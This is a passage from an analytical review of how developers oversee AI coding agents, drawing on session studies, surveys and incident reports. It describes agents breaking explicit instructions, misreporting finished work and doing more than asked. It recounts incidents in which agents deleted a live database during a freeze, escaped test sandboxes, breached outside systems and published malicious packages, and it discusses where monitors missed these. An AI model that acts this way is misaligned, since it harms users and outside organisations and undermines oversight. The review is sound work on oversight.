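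A language model flagged 29,896 possible episodes of this kind, and a second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118, or about 0.8 per session. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The table gives the share of episodes that involved each kind of problem, and an episode could involve more than one.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
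|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

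In many of the misreports, the agent announced success prematurely. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify a feature item by item, and the agent said all ten tasks were complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error because a column was missing from the database.

In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent made a cloud configuration change that replaced the system holding user accounts. The developer said this had destroyed existing users' data. The model's severity grades matched the experts' in only 64% of cases, so the exact split is uncertain.

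The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. That is plausible, but their method makes a high share of developer-prompted fixes likely, because it doesn't count episodes in which the agent repairs its own mistake before the developer objects.

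The method also misses silent defects and any problem that a developer fixed without comment, which makes the difference between editors and the command line hard to interpret. Developers on the command line complained less often, about five times per 100 messages compared with 13 in editors, and a much smaller share of their complaints concerned faulty code. Agents on the command line may have written better code, or developers there may have looked at less of it. The two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work.

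Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken instructions and misreports made up a growing share of complaints. Either better agents or less checking by developers could explain the fall. The complaint rate also depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. The original SWE-chat analysis, which Tang and colleagues cite, found that users pushed back in 41% of turns.

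When a session contained at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of containing one too, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The same kinds of problem also tended to recur. This may be partly because some developers complain more than others, but a developer who has just corrected an agent probably has good reason to check its next piece of work on that project more closely.

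### Reliance on Codex and Cursor

People are delegating more work to OpenAI's Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

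Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, finds that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users ranked between the middle and the top tenth by engagement. Each additional agent leaves less time to review the others' work, but these figures measure how much people delegate, not how much they check.

Another Cursor figure comes closer to measuring whether developers check agents' work. According to Hyrax (2026), the share of agents' changes that reached a commit (a saved version of the project) without someone separately accepting the diff rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a similar rise, from 10% to about 40%, as a share of developers who no longer check the code themselves. The measure doesn't support that description, because a developer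 can skip the accept button and still read the code later, when a colleague reviews it or before it goes live.

The Pragmatic Engineer adds that the jump coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. If developers checked less because the new model made fewer mistakes, their reliance tracked its capability more closely than the smooth trend in Claude Code suggests. They might also have checked less because of the model's reputation. To distinguish between these explanations, Cursor would need to compare how many defects reached users before and after the change.

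*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago on tens of thousands of Cursor users. More experienced developers accepted agents' code more often, and the acceptance rate rose by about 6% relative to the average with each standard deviation of experience. These developers may be better at instructing agents or judging their code, or they may give agents more clearly defined tasks.

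After Cursor made its agent the default, companies already using the product merged 39% more code changes than the trend at companies without it would predict. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. Both would probably have risen if people had been accepting much worse code. This is some of the better evidence that greater reliance need not lower quality, although neither measure includes mistakes that nobody has found.

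## What developers say about trusting and checking agents

Usage data show how often people accept an agent's work, but not what they looked at before accepting it or why they thought that was enough. Interviews and surveys can help answer both questions, although people may overstate how carefully they checked.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because people at other firms hesitated to discuss confidential work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now.

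### Oversight before, during and after a task

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight. The categories partly reflect their questions, which covered what people did before, during and after an agent's run.

Some developers begin overseeing an agent before it has a task, by setting limits and writing standing instructions. The researchers call this a priori control. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another participant maintained a file that explained the project to the agent. Others left the default settings alone, and one used an agent that another team had configured.

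Developers also plan the work with the agent. One developer had learned not to leave every decision to it, because it would make an important technical choice in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. This developer now divides projects into small pieces with defined inputs and outputs. Another writes the crucial lines of code personally when the agent keeps misunderstanding the task.

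Participants rarely monitored agents live, and those who looked at a trace mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant usually stopped an agent that had gone wrong and started again with a better prompt, because correcting it midway did not work.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. On production software, an agent often finished in a minute or less. People may watch more closely when a run takes hours, or they may do something else. These interviews give little support to Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring, but only four of the 17 participants used Claude Code.

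Participants talked most about reviewing finished work. One read every line because colleagues' decisions relied on this person knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard partly because the code was unfamiliar. One participant spent a long time understanding a program just to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also meant another review, since the agent might have changed something else.

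### When the shortcuts work

Participants could not review everything thoroughly, so they used four shortcuts.

Some developers judged an agent's work by its plan. A plan can reveal a bad choice of approach before the agent writes any code, so this is reasonable when that is the main risk. But reading the plan doesn't show whether the agent will carry it out badly or depart from it, as agents often did in the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.

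Others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One participant argued that developers could stop reading code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product's designers wanted. That would be reasonable for a function with a few precise requirements, but few large projects meet those conditions. Passing tests are the least reliable evidence when the agent writes the tests itself, as the *FeatureArc* results showed.

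A third shortcut was to skim the code. Before submitting code, one participant looked through the names and inputs of all the functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but not that a billing function ignores refunds. Another participant had the agent diagram how data moved through a large change. Such a diagram can expose a missing connection, but it may show the agent's plan rather than the code it wrote.

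Participants also tended to trust agents with work they knew little about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Trusting the agent in this way is reasonable when a mistake would have minor consequences, or when someone without expertise can check the result, as with the layout of a web page. Otherwise it is the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because people rely most on the agent where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

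One participant gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. The value of agreement depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being correct. If they always make the same errors, that chance stays at 80%.

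Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Two of the researchers first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and resolved this by looking at why developers used them. But a shortcut can be unreliable even when developers have a good reason to use it, and the interviews could not measure how many errors got through.

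### What people check and what they remember

An observational study, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. Four software engineers, with less than one year to more than ten years of experience, each used an agent called Cline to write a script that would find a particular Excel file and copy its data into a new one.

All four paid close attention at the start, and three read the plan carefully. Once the agent began working, two looked away from the screen. Another's remark about its output became the paper's title. They then mainly checked whether the new Excel file looked right, and only the one who found a problem went back and corrected the agent.

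Afterwards, without access to the code, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise the first function. The number of functions hardly matters, and opening the Excel file is a sensible test of a script that creates one. But the test covers only the files in that folder. If next month's folder contains two files that match the description, the script may choose the wrong one, and someone who has not read the code will have no reason to expect the mistake.

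A much larger group showed the same reliance on visible results. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described one occasion when they had used AI for programming. Most used ChatGPT rather than an agent. The table shows the share who mentioned each kind of check, and one account could include several.

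| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Few people reported a check that did not depend on their own judgement, though they may have done more than they mentioned. "I tested it" counted as running the code unless they described automated tests. Running code will expose a crash, but scientists often write programs because they don't know the answer, so a wrong number may look as plausible as the right one. Some avoided this problem by running the code on a small made-up dataset for which they could easily work out the answer.

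Respondents who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident that they could evaluate the output, and none of the common checks was reliably linked to confidence. Confidence was more closely related to how good respondents thought the tool was (r = .33) and how well they thought they could do the task alone (r = .30). Some may have felt sure of their checking because they already trusted the tool, in which case checking gave them little new reason to trust it. But the correlations are modest, and people may also have chosen tasks that the tool actually did well.

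### When people want the agent to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of their own code, and 10 about security flaws. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

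Shukla and colleagues responded by building Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval from a developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections. After five approved changes to one file, for example, it becomes less likely to ask about that file. This could spare developers many pointless prompts, but if they approved those changes by reflex, Hedwig would learn to ask less often without good evidence that its work was sound. Hedwig also takes failed tests into account and follows fixed limits, which should reduce this risk. The researchers evaluated it with simulated developers, so the results do not show how it would respond to a tired human developer.

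How much people want to be asked also depends on what the agent is about to do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rate it from 1 to 5 after each one.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
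| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One had told the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the message. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission even though it did the work adequately.

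The assignment check had the highest stakes because a student who submitted the wrong version could lose marks. Yet students trusted the agent about as much as they did with the schedule, and had little desire for it to ask first. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting, whereas an email reaches another person and nobody can take it back.

Reversibility may not fully explain the lost trust, because the email was also the only task that involved contacting someone. Students also rated it the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. The study shows that the same people can trust one agent to different degrees depending on the task, but it used only one agent, so it cannot show whether the task matters more than the choice of agent.

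Fifteen of the students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do. Previews suit emails because the sender knows what they want to tell the professor and can check the draft against that in a few seconds.

### What large surveys say about trust

Large surveys have mostly asked about AI in general. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools for development or planned to. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% in 2024, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Tech.co's *Survey* reported that the share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%.

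In 2026 the site offered different answers, which let people say when they trusted AI. The 14,304 responses to Stack Overflow (2026) were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
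| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and describes this as a huge increase over the previous year. That comparison is unsound because the answer options changed. A developer who distrusts the accuracy of AI but checks its work could have been among the 46% in 2025 and chosen the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Trust may well have risen as agents improved, but these figures can't show by how much.

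The most popular answer is also weak evidence about how much developers trust the agent, because somebody who accepts work after verifying it is relying on their own check. That is sensible if the check is good, but people in the experiments were confident in most of the cases where they missed a defect. "Easily verify" may therefore sometimes mean only that the output is easy to look at.

Neither year's respondents were a random sample. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), Stack Overflow recruited volunteers through its site, blog and mailing list. It may have missed developers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site.

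Opinions also vary with experience. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for a report published in November 2026. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) that 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Both groups could be right, since a beginner's code is usually easier to improve on.

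### Why people accept work from tools they distrust

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and described their responses in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The Japanese news site @IT reports in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. At least 48% of the developers therefore had some distrust of the code but did not always check it.

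The wording makes this gap look larger than it is. A developer who expects an agent to be right 95% of the time would count as not fully trusting it, and one who checks everything except throwaway prototypes would count as not always checking. Since 88% of respondents used AI for prototypes or similar trial projects, many may have had good reason to skip some reviews.

Checking also takes time, and distrust alone does not make it worthwhile. Suppose an agent's work is wrong 10% of the time, a review takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. Each review then prevents an average of 0.06 errors, so it saves time only if an error would cost more than:

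20 minutes ÷ (0.10 × 0.60) = 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours

A developer with the same trust in an agent in both cases could reasonably skip the review for an internal tool where an error takes an hour to repair, but should read every change to a payment system. If better tests or a better display cut the review to five minutes without making it less effective, reviewing would be worthwhile whenever an error would take more than 83 minutes to repair.

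Developers seem to consider the stakes when deciding what to use AI for. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. Some of the difference may be because fewer developers work on production systems or because their employers forbid using AI for that work.

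The calculation also applies only if the person who skips the review bears the consequences of an error. A developer may save 20 minutes and leave a colleague or customer to deal with them. The interviewee who read every line expected to answer colleagues' questions about the code, which was a reason to check it regardless of whether they trusted the agent.

Deadlines and complexity can lead developers to check less. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that watching and criticising every step was impossible at the speed they needed to work. A researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' study admitted to reading less of the code as a project grew longer and more complicated, and just running it to see what happened. Skipping review is worse for complicated code than for simple code, because complicated code is more likely to contain errors that running it once will not reveal.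 In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI's output.

Finally, the survey questions are about AI in general, but developers decide whether to accept a specific change from a specific agent. "AI tools" can include both a chatbot that invented a function last year and an agent that has fixed 50 small bugs without trouble. A developer who distrusts the chatbot may report distrust of AI and still rely on the agent.

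A better survey would ask people about the last piece of work they accepted from an agent, including how likely they thought it was to be correct, what they checked, and how serious a mistake would have been. O'Brien and colleagues came close by asking about a single task.

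## What incidents show about the use of logs

A developer who skips a review may expect the log to reveal any mistake later. Incidents in which agents caused harm offer some evidence on whether it will. A log can help people stop an action in time, find out about it later, or establish who was responsible, but a log that is useful for one of these purposes may be of little use for the others.

### Four incidents

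In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building with it. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order 11 times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data anyway.

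Anthropic runs security tests in which Claude models try to break into fictional companies' computers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, wrongly believed the machines had no internet access. In three tests, models entered real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

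In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

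The following month, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Incident | What people relied on | Who noticed, and how | Time from intrusion or deletion | What the records made possible |
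|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Instructions to the agent, and its own statements | Lemkin; published accounts do not explain how | Not reported | Recovery of the data from an earlier version |
| Claude tests | A belief that the machines were offline | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three; over six months for the fourth | Warnings to the organisations, and experiments on why the models acted as they did |
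| Medicare | The website's access restrictions | OpenAI, by reviewing old runs | Up to 54 days | A list of what the agent had read and written |
| Hugging Face | An isolated test environment | Hugging Face first; OpenAI through an alert | Within five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | A match between the two companies' evidence |

In each case, people relied mainly on a barrier they thought would hold. Anthropic acknowledges that it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Without that check, its staff would have felt equally safe whether the machines were online or offline, so their trust in the barrier does not meet Jacovi and colleagues' standard for warranted trust.

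### Stopping an action in time

The Hugging Face case was the only one in which a monitoring system warned anyone beforehand. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a security test, which were using a software storage service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue.

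On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the same service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. Tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way onto the internet the next day, and the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July.

The staff had useful records but did not understand what they meant. In May, one internal team saw agents using a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise its significance. Their decisions may have seemed more reasonable at the time than they do in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and when real threats are rare, most alerts will be false.

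OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would help only if the team then stopped the test, which it did not do on 27 June. Staff were unsure in June and let the agent continue. A new rule addresses this problem more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

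In the Claude tests, people had plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about its 30th action and published the malicious package at around its 1,400th. Anthropic says monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The quickest response came from PyPI, the public site where the model had put the package. Its automatic security system removed the package within about an hour, without access to Claude's log. By then, the 15 systems had already run it.

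Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier. But these tests used known incidents, and monitors may do less well on failures of a kind their designers have not seen.

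A log could have done little to stop the Replit deletion. A command that deletes a database can finish before a person has read it, and Lemkin had no way to enforce the freeze. Replit responded by giving apps separate databases for development and live use, so the agent would not normally be able to reach live data. It also announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

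### Finding it later

The Claude and Medicare cases show that logs can reveal harm that everyone missed at the time. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions, and the Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

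Logs help uncover incidents only if someone searches them. Anthropic had records of the earliest of the first three incidents from April, but did not begin looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had found all three by the next day.

The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the initial scan, which excluded 98% of the transcripts, and on Claude's judgement of the rest.

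Finding the problem did not immediately help the people affected. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The message went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency saw it the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. More than a third of the delay between the breach and the email came after OpenAI found the problem, so a better search would have removed only part of it.

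### Establishing responsibility

The Hugging Face case provides the strongest evidence that records can establish which agent caused harm. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. While investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. The companies had collected this evidence separately, which makes the match much more convincing than either company's account alone.

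Australia depended more heavily on OpenAI's records. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had opened patient records. The reliability of that statement depends on how complete OpenAI's log is. The government has begun its own forensic investigation. Even a perfect log would not settle whether anyone broke the law, which ministers have asked a taskforce to examine.

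Records can also mislead investigators if they contain the agent's explanation of its own behaviour. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and SaaStr repeated this in its account of the cause. But the same agent had just been wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data. SaaStr suggests that it made that error simply because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

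Anthropic made a similar mistake even though it had a much fuller record. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

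Researchers used the transcripts to test the explanation. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, then let the model continue. It acknowledged possible harm more often but was not measurably less likely to go on. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company's training of the model was therefore partly responsible, along with the faulty network setting.

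### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for record-keeping and human oversight. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An ordinary coding agent would not usually be high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Other articles generally require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. The fourth Claude incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.

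Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the situation, those responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it has done;
- intervene or bring it safely to a stop.

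A log alone could not meet this duty. It can help people detect unexpected behaviour and interpret results, but it cannot override a decision or stop a system, and if people read it only afterwards, it provides no oversight while the system is running. The Hugging Face case suggests that an alert and a person with the power to stop the system may not be enough either, because that person also has to recognise what the alert means.

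A log is also unlikely to make anyone aware of automation bias, and awareness may not change what they do. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, most students who had only been warned about an aid's failures still missed its first failure. A company could satisfy the wording of the rule with such a warning and not reduce overreliance much. Practice with deliberately planted errors would probably reduce it more. The Act also mentions automation bias particularly for systems that advise people on decisions, but an agent may act before anyone sees its output.

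Public descriptions of agents cover recording actions much more often than stopping or correcting them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop an action. Two described how to recover from a bad action, and one described how someone affected could challenge it. The researchers chose detailed technical sources, and companies may have controls they do not describe, so these figures do not show how common the controls are.

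Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### What case reports leave out

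Incidents become public because something went wrong, so there is usually nothing to report when someone reads a log, notices a bad command and stops the agent. Suppose agents at one company attempt 100 dangerous actions and monitoring stops 96, while agents at another attempt four and monitoring stops none. Both companies will have four incidents to disclose. To compare their monitoring, outsiders would need to know how many alerts it raised, how many of those led staff to intervene, and how many harmful actions it missed.

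Logs may also be worse at finding past harm than these cases suggest, because an intrusion that no log recorded might never be discovered. Three of the four cases happened in companies' own tests, with the usual safeguards reduced or missing, so they provide little evidence of how often monitoring protects ordinary users.

The main accounts come from people with an interest in how others see the incident. Anthropic and OpenAI described their own failures in detail, but they chose what to include, and both argued that the safeguards in their products would have caught much of the behaviour. Both have brought in outside reviewers, which should help. There is much less evidence about the Replit case. According to TechTarget, Lemkin posted what appeared to be screenshots of the chat, but The Stack pointed out that he did not publish the full prompts or sequence of events. NDTV reported that Replit's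 chief executive promised an investigation into what had happened.

Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that the company knew. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters published a story about it. It then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.
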